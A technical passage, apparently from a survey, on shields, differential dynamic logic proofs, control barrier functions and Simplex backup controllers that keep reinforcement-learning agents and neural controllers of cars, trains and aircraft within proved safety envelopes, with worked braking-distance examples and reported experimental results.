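A shield can use the winning region to give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from before it acts. Alshiekh and colleagues call this a preemptive shield. For a learning agent, this is like acting in an environment where the unsafe actions do not exist. A post-posed shield instead lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. This works even for a finished agent that nobody can retrain and that has no information about the shield.

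When a shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designer must decide what reward to assign to the agent's original proposal. A penalty discourages the agent from proposing the action again but does not guarantee that it will stop. If the proposal instead receives the reward that the replacement earned, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, since it is not penalized for them. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

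The winning region also doesn't determine which safe action should replace an unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. Corsi and colleagues pick the safe action closest to the proposed one, though they call finding the best one an open problem.

### The first experiments with learning agents

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four tasks.

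In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting walls. One grid also had a moving opponent to avoid, and the other had bombs, on which the robot was not allowed to stay for more than two consecutive steps. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. In a simulation of a car driving round a block, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. The water-tank agents reached an optimal policy with or without a shield, but took much less time with one.

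The fourth task was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation of the oxygen rule and left the agent's score about the same.

These were small simulated tasks, and the shields had unusually good information. In *Seaquest*, the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. Readings from real sensors can be inexact and can arrive late. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extended shields to handle delayed observations and tested them in a driving simulator.

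### State explosion

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of things a model has to track. Ten cars like the one above have 24¹⁰ joint states, about 63 trillion. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main obstacle to computing shields for larger systems.

The usual remedy is to leave out of the model whatever doesn't affect safety. The *Seaquest* shield tracks depth, oxygen and divers, and ignores the millions of possible screen images. Programs can also store a large set of states as a compact logical formula instead of a list.

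For a robot with continuous position and heading, Corsi and colleagues divide the possible values into cells and treat the robot as if it could be anywhere in its current cell. The shield remains correct but may refuse safe actions near the edge of the winning region. Smaller cells reduce these refusals but take longer to process. The whole calculation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest of three grids and 19 minutes on the finest. Proofs about the equations of motion do not need a grid.

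Rules about numbers pose a similar problem, since an integer has infinitely many values. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, solve it by tracking only the comparisons that the rules mention. In their example the environment supplies an integer *x* at each step and the agent answers with an integer *y*, under these rules:

- If *x* < 10, the next *y* must be greater than 9.
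- If *x* ≥ 10, the current *y* must be at most *x*.

The only comparisons that matter are *x* < 10, *y* > 9 and *y* ≤ *x*. The inputs fall into three groups, *x* < 9, *x* = 9 and *x* ≥ 10, according to which combinations of truth values the agent can still produce by choosing *y*. This gives a finite game, and an SMT solver converts the winning moves back into numbers. Suppose *x* is 5 and then 10, and the agent responds to the 10 with *y* = 11. The first rule requires *y* > 9 and the second requires *y* ≤ 10, so the shield changes *y* to 10. If the first rule had required *y* > 10, no *y* would be legal for these inputs, so the winning region would be empty and no shield could exist.

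Merging groups makes the game smaller but the shield stricter. If the program treats every *x* below 9 like 9, the shield will overrule some harmless answers. On 13 sets of rules, Rodríguez and colleagues' method took 0.157 milliseconds on average to produce an output, compared with 0.557 for Wu and colleagues' 2019 method.

### Calling the shield less often

Even a fast shield can be slow compared with a small neural network. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple navigation task called Particle World. They trained more than 250 agents and kept the best five, none of which collided with anything in 100 random trials. A verifier for neural networks nevertheless found inputs on which each would act unsafely. A shield prevented all collisions, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as much computing time.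 Most of that work was unnecessary, because the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions.

The solution is to find out in advance where the network can fail. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that do not, and the verifier then checks the ones that look safe. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions. Searching that many at every step would also be slow, so another program merges neighbouring regions. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which adds computing time but does not reduce safety. At run time, the system calls the shield only when the current input falls in a region that might be unsafe.

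In Particle World the shield was then active for 29–45 per cent of the steps, and the computing time fell to 13–22 times that of the unshielded agent. On a second task, in which a robot navigates without a map, the ratio fell from 4.4–4.8 to 1.5–3.6. The researchers skipped the verifier on this task to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

Verifying the regions took 1.4 to 2.3 hours for each Particle World agent on a cluster with 160 processors. Each result applies to only one trained network, so the engineer has to repeat the verification after any retraining.

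### Rules that change at run time

A robot exploring an unknown building discovers obstacles, and each discovery changes which states are safe. Corsi and colleagues designed their 2025 shields for this case. On their coarsest grid, the robot's field of view contains 400 cells, any of which may hold an obstacle. That gives 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of obstacles, too many to compute a shield for each.

Instead, they compute 400 shields in advance, one for an obstacle in each cell. When the robot sees obstacles in several cells, the program takes the corresponding shields and keeps only the actions that all of them permit. This can leave states with no permitted action, for example when one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program therefore runs the fixed-point algorithm again to remove these states and any that lead inevitably to them, examining far fewer transitions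 than a calculation from scratch would. Because each of the 400 shields is the most permissive for its own obstacle, the combined shield is the most permissive for all the obstacles together, relative to the grid.

Obstacles may also lie just out of view, so each shield treats everything beyond the field of view as unsafe. After a step, a newly visible obstacle may leave the new shield with no safe action in the robot's current state. The robot then keeps using the old shield, which is still valid because the proof assumes that obstacles do not move.

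Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than recomputing it. The simulated robot takes a step every 0.1 seconds, so adaptations that take a few seconds would fall far behind a real robot. In some runs, the robot stayed safe but got stuck.

### Keeping the goal within reach

A robot that enters a corridor too narrow to turn round in may stay safe for ever but never reach its destination. A shield can keep the destination reachable by limiting the winning region to states from which the robot can still get there, though it does not make the robot go there. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, build such shields from rules in a restricted form called GR(1). The rules list assumptions about the environment and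 guarantees that the system must then provide, including goals that it must achieve repeatedly. Computing a controller from GR(1) rules takes polynomial time, whereas with full temporal logic the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Such a shield depends on its assumptions. In one example, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict and no action is legal.

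Georgescu and colleagues add a monitor that detects a broken assumption and a program that repairs the rules. The program first weakens the assumptions to fit what happened. If no shield can provide the old guarantees under the weaker assumptions, the program weakens the guarantees too. It then computes a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane. Guaranteeing that the pump eventually clears the water also requires a new assumption that methane-free periods of two steps keep recurring.

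The repaired shield satisfied the new rules in every test of the mine, with an average reward of −765. A fixed controller computed from the same repaired rules also complied every time but averaged only −1,018, because it could not learn when pumping carried a smaller penalty. An agent with an unrepaired shield averaged −747 but violated the rules. In a version of *Seaquest* where the oxygen suddenly drains twice as fast, the original shield failed because it was designed for the slower rate. The repaired shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen, but the submarine no longer reached all the required depths.

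In these results, "safe" means compliant with the repaired rules, which may guarantee less than the originals. In the mine, the program resolved the conflict by allowing a greater risk of flooding to avoid an explosion. Most people would agree with that choice, but the logic alone does not show that an explosion is worse than a flood. The changes are short formulas that an engineer can read. Georgescu and colleagues warn that the repair may become too slow when the rules are long or the assumptions fail often.

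## Proving braking and steering limits with differential dynamic logic

A car's position and speed vary continuously, and the car keeps moving between its controller's decisions. A grid can only approximate this motion. Engineers can instead prove an envelope directly from the equations of motion. Such a proof covers every position and speed, and it gives the shield a short formula to evaluate.

Many of these proofs use differential dynamic logic, or dL, which André Platzer published in 2008. A person writes the model and usually finds the invariant, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof. The KeYmaera X tutorial page (2016) lists uses of the logic in railways, cars, aircraft and surgical robots.

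### A program that includes the physics

A model in dL is a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, build a model of a water tank from these pieces:

| Notation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Set *x* to the value of *e* |
| `x := *` | Set *x* to any real number |
| `?Q` | Continue if *Q* is true, otherwise abandon the run |
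| `x' = f(x) & Q` | Let *x* change at the rate *f*(*x*) for any length of time during which *Q* stays true |
| `α ; β` | Run α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | Run either α or β |
| `α*` | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |

Suppose a car at position *x* drives at speed *v* towards a wall at position *m*. At each decision, the controller sets the acceleration *a* either to −*B*, which is full braking, or to *A*. It makes a decision at least once every *T* seconds. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the same model for a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. With the formulas slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

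```
initial:  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2B(m − x)
control:  a := −B  ∪  ( ?(v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2Tv) ≤ 2B(m − x)) ; a := A )
physics:  t := 0 ; { x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 }
safe:     x ≤ m
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The clock *t* makes the physics hand over to the controller after at most *T* seconds, and the condition *v* ≥ 0 stops a braking car from rolling backwards. The claim to prove is

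initial → [(control ; physics)*] safe.

The formula means that if the car starts in a state that meets the initial condition, it has not passed the wall after any number of rounds of control followed by physics, whatever choices are made in either. The square brackets mean "after every run". They also cover every moment during a run, because the physics may stop at any time and each stopping point counts as the end of a run.

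### One controller that stands for every agent

The control program can always brake, and it can accelerate whenever the test succeeds. The proof has to cover both options at every decision, so it holds for any agent that accelerates only when the test succeeds. A control program that leaves choices open in this way is called a control envelope.

The controller can also choose from a continuous range of actions. The step `a := *` sets the acceleration to any number, the same operation as havoc in the earlier software proofs. The test that follows serves as *Allow* and discards every run in which the number is too large.

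The square brackets exclude abandoned runs, so a controller whose tests always fail would satisfy any safety claim. The fallback obligation rules this out. Feng and colleagues write it as Inv → ⟨control⟩ true, where the angle brackets mean "after at least one run". The car's controller meets this obligation because braking has no test that could fail.

### The stopping distance

A car that brakes at rate *B* takes *v*/*B* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/(2*B*). It can stop before the wall if *x* + *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *m*, or equivalently

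*v*² ≤ 2*B*(*m* − *x*).

This set of states is the invariant. A car outside it hits the wall even under full braking, so no correct shield can allow a larger set.

The test for accelerating follows from the invariant. Suppose the controller accelerates and then has no chance to act for *T* seconds. The car travels *vT* + *AT*²/2 and reaches the speed *v* + *AT*, from which it needs another (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) to stop. All of this has to fit in front of the wall:

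*vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *m* − *x*.

Multiplying by 2*B* and collecting terms gives the test in the control program:

*v*² + (*A* + *B*)(*AT*² + 2*Tv*) ≤ 2*B*(*m* − *x*).

For example, suppose the car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *B* = 5 m/s², *A* = 2 m/s² and *T* = 0.5 s. If it brakes at once, it stops in 20²/10 = 40 m. If it accelerates for half a second first, it travels 10.25 m, reaches 21 m/s and needs another 44.1 m to stop, for a total of 54.35 m. With 50 m left, the car can still stop in time, but the shield has to refuse a request to accelerate. If the controller acted every 0.1 s, accelerating first and then braking would take only 42.81 m, so faster reactions make the envelope more permissive.

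The proof obligations are the same as for the budget. The invariant holds at the start because it is part of the initial condition. It implies safety because *v*² is never negative, so *m* − *x* can't be negative either. For acceleration, the invariant has to hold at every moment up to *T*, since the controller may act again early. The left side of the test is smaller for any shorter time *t*, so passing the test for *T* is enough. We still have to show that braking preserves the invariant.

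### Motion without a formula for the path

One way to prove a braking limit is to solve the equations of motion and substitute the solution into the invariant. When the solutions are polynomials, as they are here, and the model contains no unknown functions, an algorithm can decide whether the resulting arithmetic formula is true. Many systems have much more complicated solutions, or no closed-form solution.

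A differential invariant avoids the solution. The engineer looks only at the rate at which a quantity changes, and shows that it never changes in the bad direction. Take *q* = *v*² + 2*Bx*, so that the invariant becomes *q* ≤ 2*Bm*. While the car brakes, *v*′ = −*B* and *x*′ = *v*, and therefore

*q*′ = 2*vv*′ + 2*Bx*′ = −2*Bv* + 2*Bv* = 0.

Since *q* stays constant, it can't rise above 2*Bm*. Barrier functions, which control engineers developed for similar problems, also rely on rates of change.

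If air resistance slows the car by a further *cv*², the solution contains a tangent and a logarithm, and if gusts of wind keep changing *c*, no formula for the path exists. Checking the differential invariant still takes one line, because *q*′ = −2*cv*³, which is never positive as long as *c* isn't negative.

A similar argument covers steering. If the wall is long and straight, and the car is heading at an angle θ to the shortest line to it, the car approaches the wall at the rate *v* cos θ. Under full braking, *q*′ = −2*Bv* + 2*Bv* cos θ, which is never positive because a cosine is at most 1. The stopping distance is therefore enough however the agent steers, provided the brakes work as well in a turn as on a straight.

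The car can also avoid the wall by turning away until it drives parallel to it. If *r* is the radius of its tightest turn, this takes up *r*(1 − sin θ) of the distance to the wall, so the invariant is

*x* + *r*(1 − sin θ) ≤ *m*.

During the turn, θ grows at the rate *v*/*r*, and the left side changes at the rate *v* cos θ − *r*(*v*/*r*) cos θ = 0. If the tyres can provide 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the tightest turn at 20 m/s has a radius of 80 m. Heading straight at the wall, the car needs 80 m to turn away and 40 m to stop. But if its path makes an angle of 30 degrees with the wall (θ = 60°), turning uses 10.7 m of the gap, while braking in a straight line uses 20 m. A shield with both fallbacks can therefore accept any state that satisfies either invariant.

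### Filling in the conditions automatically

Finding these formulas by hand is harder for an aircraft than for a car and a wall. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates the search. The engineer supplies the differential equations, the possible actions and a sketch of the envelope with blanks for the conditions. For the car, the blanks would be the condition on the starting state and the test before accelerating.

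The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment, like the one for finite models. Here there are infinitely many states, so it can't go through them and remove the losing ones. Kabra and colleagues show that a formula in a logic of games describes the most permissive solution, but the formula contains the game, so a shield couldn't evaluate it directly. The algorithm extracts ordinary arithmetic by executing the program on symbols instead of numbers. Where necessary, it replaces the game with a simpler one whose solution is still safe but may be stricter than it has to be.

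*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes another pipeline for producing envelopes, which also relies on dL for the final proof.

### Testing the controller and the world at run time

A proof about the control program does not by itself cover the neural network that drives the car. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, connects the two by deriving run-time tests from the proved model.

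The controller test compares the values before a decision with the values after it, which carry a plus sign. A decision passes if some run of the control program leads from the old values to the new ones. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, the derivation begins by writing this condition with the angle brackets of dL. The prover then removes the program step by step, turning choices into "or" and tests into "and". For the car, this leaves:

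*a*⁺ = −*B*, or *a*⁺ = *A* and *v*² + (*A* + *B*)(*AT*² + 2*Tv*) ≤ 2*B*(*m* − *x*).

The controller must also leave *x* and *v* unchanged, since only the physics may change them. Every step of the derivation is a proof step, so nobody has to trust a programmer to copy the condition correctly. The shield brakes if a decision fails the test.

The physics test checks whether the world still behaves like the model. After *t*⁺ seconds, the speed should be *v* + *at*⁺ and the position *x* + *vt*⁺ + *at*⁺²/2, with *t*⁺ no greater than *T*. Real measurements never match these equations exactly, so a usable model must allow a range of values. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts the physics test with the older Simplex monitors, which checked only whether the controls were safe.

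Suppose the road is icy and the brakes manage only 3 m/s² instead of 5. After half a second of braking from 20 m/s, the car is moving at 18.5 m/s instead of the 17.5 m/s the model predicts, so the physics test fails. At this braking rate, the car needs about 67 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the shield let it get within 55 m of the wall before braking, it will crash even though the test correctly detected the mismatch. Mitsch and Platzer state that the fallback is provably safe only if there is a limit on how far reality can depart from the model and the envelope includes a margin for that departure. Without such a limit, the shield can start the fallback early but can't guarantee that it will prevent a crash.

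In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proofs to executable code for robots and used another prover to check KeYmaera X itself.

### Proving that a network stays inside the envelope

A shield is unnecessary if it would never reject the network's actions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows that this can be proved for small networks. The network's action must pass the controller test in every state in the invariant. For the car, the acceleration test must hold whenever *v*² ≤ 2*B*(*m* − *x*) and the network's action is to accelerate.

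Safety for an unlimited time then follows by induction. Checking the network involves no differential equations because the dL proof already covers the motion.

The condition to be checked contains squares such as *v*², but standard verifiers for ReLU networks accept only linear conditions. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the whole network is made up of linear functions, each covering one region of the inputs. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve in the condition between straight pieces, run a standard verifier, and then check the exact condition in every region where the verifier reports a possible violation. The network is a single linear function within such a region, which makes the exact problem small enough for an SMT solver.

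Teuber and colleagues ran their main test on networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six layers of 45 units and can give nine different pieces of advice. The test covered eight cases, which differ in the advice the pilot received previously, with the other aircraft in level flight. The networks were proved safe when the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. In the other six cases, the tool found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe behaviour, and listing them all took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per case. In one example, the network advises a climbing pilot to descend, and the two aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

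Even the two positive results are narrow. They exclude the advice "clear of conflict", and when Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found unsafe advice in these two cases too. The networks had 270 units and were the largest they had verified. This was progress, since earlier methods with guarantees for unlimited time had stopped at about 30 units in similar settings, but a language model is many orders of magnitude larger.

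### A highway, a specification and a simulator that disagreed

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies all of these techniques to the highway case study of the ABZ 2025 conference. In the case study, a neural network drives a car in a single lane and has to avoid the cars around it. The organizers supplied a written specification and a simulator called highway-env.

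In this model, the wall is replaced by another car that can brake or accelerate at any time. The network's car reacts at least every *T* seconds, and its braking strength may vary above a guaranteed minimum. When it is behind the other car, the invariant requires that it could still stop behind that car if the front car braked as hard as possible and the rear car had only its guaranteed braking. For example, if both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, maximum braking of 8 m/s² stops the front car in 25 m, and guaranteed braking of 5 m/s² stops the rear car in 40 m. The gap between them must therefore be more than 15 m.

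The controller test has three cases:

- If the car brakes at least as hard as the guaranteed minimum, the test assumes only the minimum, because the extra force may not last.
- If it brakes more gently but will still stop before the next decision, the test uses the actual braking rate.
- Otherwise, the test adds the distance the car may cover before its next decision and then assumes the guaranteed minimum.

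KeYmaera X checked the eight finished proofs in about three minutes total. It spent more than half of that time showing that a simplified test for the network was equivalent to the original. These figures don't include the hours people spent finding the proofs.

Prebet and colleagues then found that the simulator did not meet its own specification. According to the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's standard configuration, "brake" only lowers a target speed by one step, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s gets a new target of 15 m/s and speeds up. Because no proof based on the specification could apply to this configuration, they switched the simulator to direct control of acceleration and trained a new network.

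This network was unsafe too. In 3.6 hours, the verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which the network violated the controller test. Simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop. The simulated drivers almost never brake hard, so training rarely required the network to respond to hard braking. The simulator also always provided the strongest braking, although the specification guarantees only the weakest.

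Prebet and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which the front car braked hard and the starting state was inside the invariant. The network crashed in 996 of them without a shield. Adding one prevented every crash and raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47. Two kinds of shield worked equally well: one replaced an unsafe action with the fallback, and the other took the network's most probable safe action, as in Fulton and Platzer's work.

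The shield would normally run a physics test and rely on the proof only while the world matches the model. The simulator differed from the model so often that this test would have switched off the protection in most states, so Prebet and colleagues checked only whether the current state was inside the invariant. The lack of crashes is good evidence that the shield works in this simulator, but the proof alone doesn't guarantee that it does.

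A second, smaller network, trained with frequent emergency stops and better starting positions, drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of unsafe behaviour that these tests had missed. Simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

In 221 of these simulations, the car would have crashed even if it had braked fully from the beginning, which the dL proof rules out. These crashes were caused by numerical error in the simulator, which moves cars in short time steps and gives results that depend on the length of the step. For example, if a program updates a braking car's speed only at the end of each 0.1-second step, a car that should stop from 20 m/s in 40 m takes 41 m. With 0.01-second steps, it takes 40.1 m. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, the impossible crashes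 disappeared, while nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained.

They blamed the simulator throughout because they could check it against a written specification. Without one, it would be much harder to tell whether the simulator or the model was wrong.

### Envelopes that widen as the agent learns

If engineers don't know how well a vehicle brakes, they have to build a fixed model around the worst case, and the vehicle will always drive slowly. Feng and colleagues avoid this by proving the envelope for all possible values of an unknown quantity at once. The formula contains bounds on the quantity, and the shield substitutes better bounds as measurements arrive.

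In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θ*u* + φ, where *u* is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If *B* is the strongest braking the controller can command, the guaranteed braking is the smallest possible θ times *B*, minus the largest possible φ. Suppose *B* is 5 m/s², and θ could initially be as low as 0.6 and φ as high as 0.5. The guaranteed braking is then 2.5 m/s², and the train needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.4 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 45 m. The engineer must also prove that better bounds can only enlarge the invariant. Otherwise, updating the bounds could leave the train outside the envelope.

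The unknown can be a whole function, such as the slope of the track at each position. Suppose the pull of the slope changes by at most *k* per metre. The shield stores an upper bound *y* on the pull at the train's current position and increases it at the rate *y*′ = *kv* as the train moves at speed *v*. The real pull can't grow faster than that, so it stays at or below *y* between measurements. This inequality is another differential invariant, and the proof needs no equation for the track.

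Because measurements contain noise, each new bound has some small probability of being wrong. The designer caps the sum of these probabilities, for example at one in a million. Once the sum reaches the cap, the bounds stop improving, but the train can keep using the last ones. The agent can learn which measurements to combine and when, but it must choose before seeing their values. Otherwise it could keep the most favourable readings and discard the rest.

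Feng and colleagues tested five settings in simulation. The shielded agents never crashed, either in training or afterwards. The table gives average figures for the agents without a shield, and compares the rewards with those under an adaptive shield and a fixed one:

| Setting | Training crashes, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
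| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train, irregular tracks and little noise | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train, regular tracks and more noise | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The theorem already predicts that crashes will be extremely rare when the world matches the model, so the rewards are the more interesting result. The adaptive shields recovered much of the reward that the fixed ones lost, and added at most 15 per cent to the computing time during training. KeYmaera X proved 27 of the 32 proof obligations automatically or with a trivial hint, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in less than an hour.

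The difference is clearest at the river. The robot doesn't know where the bridge is and can see it only from nearby with its lamp on. A fixed shield keeps the robot out of the water but can't use what the lamp reveals, so the robot never learned to cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

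## Barrier functions and backup controllers

Control engineers often write invariants for moving systems in two other forms. A barrier function measures how much room is left before the edge of the envelope, and the controller must use up that room more slowly as less of it remains. A backup controller defines the envelope indirectly, as the set of states from which it can still keep the system safe.

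### A limit that tightens near the edge

A barrier function *h* gives every state a number, which is zero or positive inside the envelope and negative outside it. The control must keep the rate of change of *h* at or above a limit that depends on *h* itself:

*h*′ ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Far from the edge, *h* is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, *h* is 0 and may not fall at all.

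To see why the system can't cross the edge, multiply *h* by exp(α*t*). By the product rule,

(exp(α*t*) *h*)′ = exp(α*t*) (*h*′ + α*h*) ≥ 0.

The product never decreases, so *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) exp(−α*t*). If *h* is positive at the start, it stays positive however long the run lasts. This holds no matter how the agent picks its controls, as long as they satisfy the inequality at every moment.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) also covers reciprocal barriers such as 1/*h*, which grow without limit as the state nears the edge of the safe set. The proof for these barriers shows that they can't become infinite in finite time.

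Engineers call *h* a control barrier function if it restricts which inputs a controller can choose. If the controller is fixed, they call *h* a barrier certificate and only have to check how *h* changes under that controller.

### The nearest permitted control

Suppose a robot moves along a line at position *x*, the controller sets its speed *u* directly, and there is a wall at *x* = 1. Take *h* = 1 − *x* and α = 2. Since *x*′ = *u*, we have *h*′ = −*u*, and the condition becomes

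*u* ≤ 2(1 − *x*).

At *x* = 0.9, the highest permitted speed is 0.2. If the agent proposes a speed of 1, the filter reduces it to 0.2, the nearest permitted value. The filter doesn't change a proposal of 0.1 or any proposal to back away from the wall. If the robot starts at 0 and the agent always proposes 1, the robot drives at full speed until *x* = 0.5. The filter then slows it gradually, so it takes another 0.8 seconds to reach 0.9 and never reaches the wall. With α = 10, the robot could keep full speed until 0.9.

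When there are several controls, such as steering and thrust, the filter picks the permitted combination with the smallest squared distance from the agent's proposal. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives this rule for systems in which *h*′ is a linear function of the control. The permitted controls then lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the filter finds the nearest one by solving a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimization problem.

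The filter is powerless if the control doesn't affect *h*′. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this can happen even with unlimited actuators. A car whose controller sets the acceleration *a* is an example. If *h* is the distance to the wall, *m* − *x*, then *h*′ = −*v* whatever *a* is. The engineer can solve this by building the stopping distance into the barrier, with *h* = 2*B*(*m* − *x*) − *v*². For a moving car, the condition becomes

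*a* ≤ α*h*/(2*v*) − *B*.

Full braking (*a* = −*B*) satisfies this condition everywhere in the envelope. If *B* = 5 m/s² and α = 2, a car travelling at 20 m/s with 50 m left has an upper limit of 0 on *a*, so it may hold its speed but not accelerate.

With a badly chosen barrier, the filter can reach a state where it permits no available control, because the safety condition requires more than the actuators can deliver. For linear systems, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that an engineer can run in advance to confirm that a permitted control exists throughout a region. This requirement is the fallback obligation again, and a filter that does not meet it has no safety guarantee when one is needed.

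### Between one decision and the next

The proof assumes that the filter corrects the control continuously, but a computer sets the control at intervals and holds it until the next decision. At *x* = 0.9, the filter allows the robot to drive at 0.2. If the controller holds that speed for more than 0.5 seconds, the robot hits the wall at *x* = 1, even though the continuous proof is correct.

If the controller decides every *T* seconds, the robot covers at most a fraction α*T* of the remaining gap before the next decision, so it is safe if *T* ≤ 1/α. A larger α lets the agent get closer at speed but requires a faster computer, because the maximum time between decisions falls from half a second at α = 2 to a tenth of a second at α = 10.

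This bound is simple because the robot's speed stays constant while the controller holds *u*. In most systems, *h*′ changes during the interval, so the engineer has to add a margin. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) uses a model to predict *h* at the next decision and requires it to exceed the usual limit by δ, a bound on how far *h* can move within one interval. This keeps *h* at or above δ at each decision, so it can't become negative before the next one. The margin grows in proportion to *T*. For a robot with a top speed of 1 and ten decisions a second, δ would be 0.1, which is more cautious than this robot needs.

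Such margins can be so large that the system no longer does its job. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) derives three less restrictive conditions. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding obstacles and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, the new methods completed tasks on which existing ones failed.

Another option is to accept a small overshoot. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that for any tolerance *d*, the system stays where *h* ≥ −*d* if the error from holding the control input constant between samples is small enough. An engineer can then set the barrier slightly inside the real limit, so that the overshoot doesn't cross that limit.

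### A backup that can still recover

Safety filters can also make the control chatter, or jump rapidly back and forth. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives this as one reason to prefer the Simplex architecture on small computers. Simplex leaves the agent's action unchanged until the next step might take the system out of the region from which a verified backup controller can recover. The backup then takes over completely. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

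The proof is about a set *R* of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) requires that every state in *R* is acceptable, and that the backup, starting anywhere in *R*, keeps the system in *R* for ever. Let Reach(*s*, *a*) contain every state that the system might pass through before the next decision if it starts in *s* and carries out *a*. The switch accepts the agent's action only if

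Reach(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *R*.

The invariant is that the current state is in *R*, meaning the backup can still keep the system safe. The test ensures that an accepted action preserves the invariant, and the backup preserves it if the switch rejects the action. The test covers the whole interval between decisions, so the problem of held controls doesn't arise for the agent. It can still arise for the backup, which also runs on a computer. For this reason, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) defines the invariant set using a backup that updates its control at the same fixed interval.

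An engineer can test whether a state is in *R* without having a formula for *R*. If the backup brings a car to rest, a program can simulate the braking from that state and check whether the car stops in time. But *R* depends on one particular backup, so it may be smaller than the greatest fixed point, which allows for every possible way of staying safe.

A switch can use less computation by checking only the current state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the common technique of shrinking *R* by the greatest distance the state can move in one time step and switching to the backup as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. The backup then takes over even if the agent was about to turn back by itself.

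The safety proof allows the agent to regain control whenever the test succeeds. But rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the backup in control for a minimum time, called the dwell time, so that the system can settle before the agent regains control.

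### Reachable sets

A single simulation of the agent's action is not enough for the test, because sensor measurements are inexact. Suppose a car's sensors measure its speed as 20 m/s, accurate to 0.5 m/s, and its distance from a wall as 52 m, accurate to 1 m. The agent proposes to hold this speed for half a second. On the measured values, the car covers 10 m in that time and needs another 40 m to brake at 5 m/s², so the simulated car stops in time and the proposal passes. But the real car may be 51 m from the wall and moving at 20.5 m/s. It would then cover 10.25 m before braking and need another 42 m to stop, so it would hit the wall.

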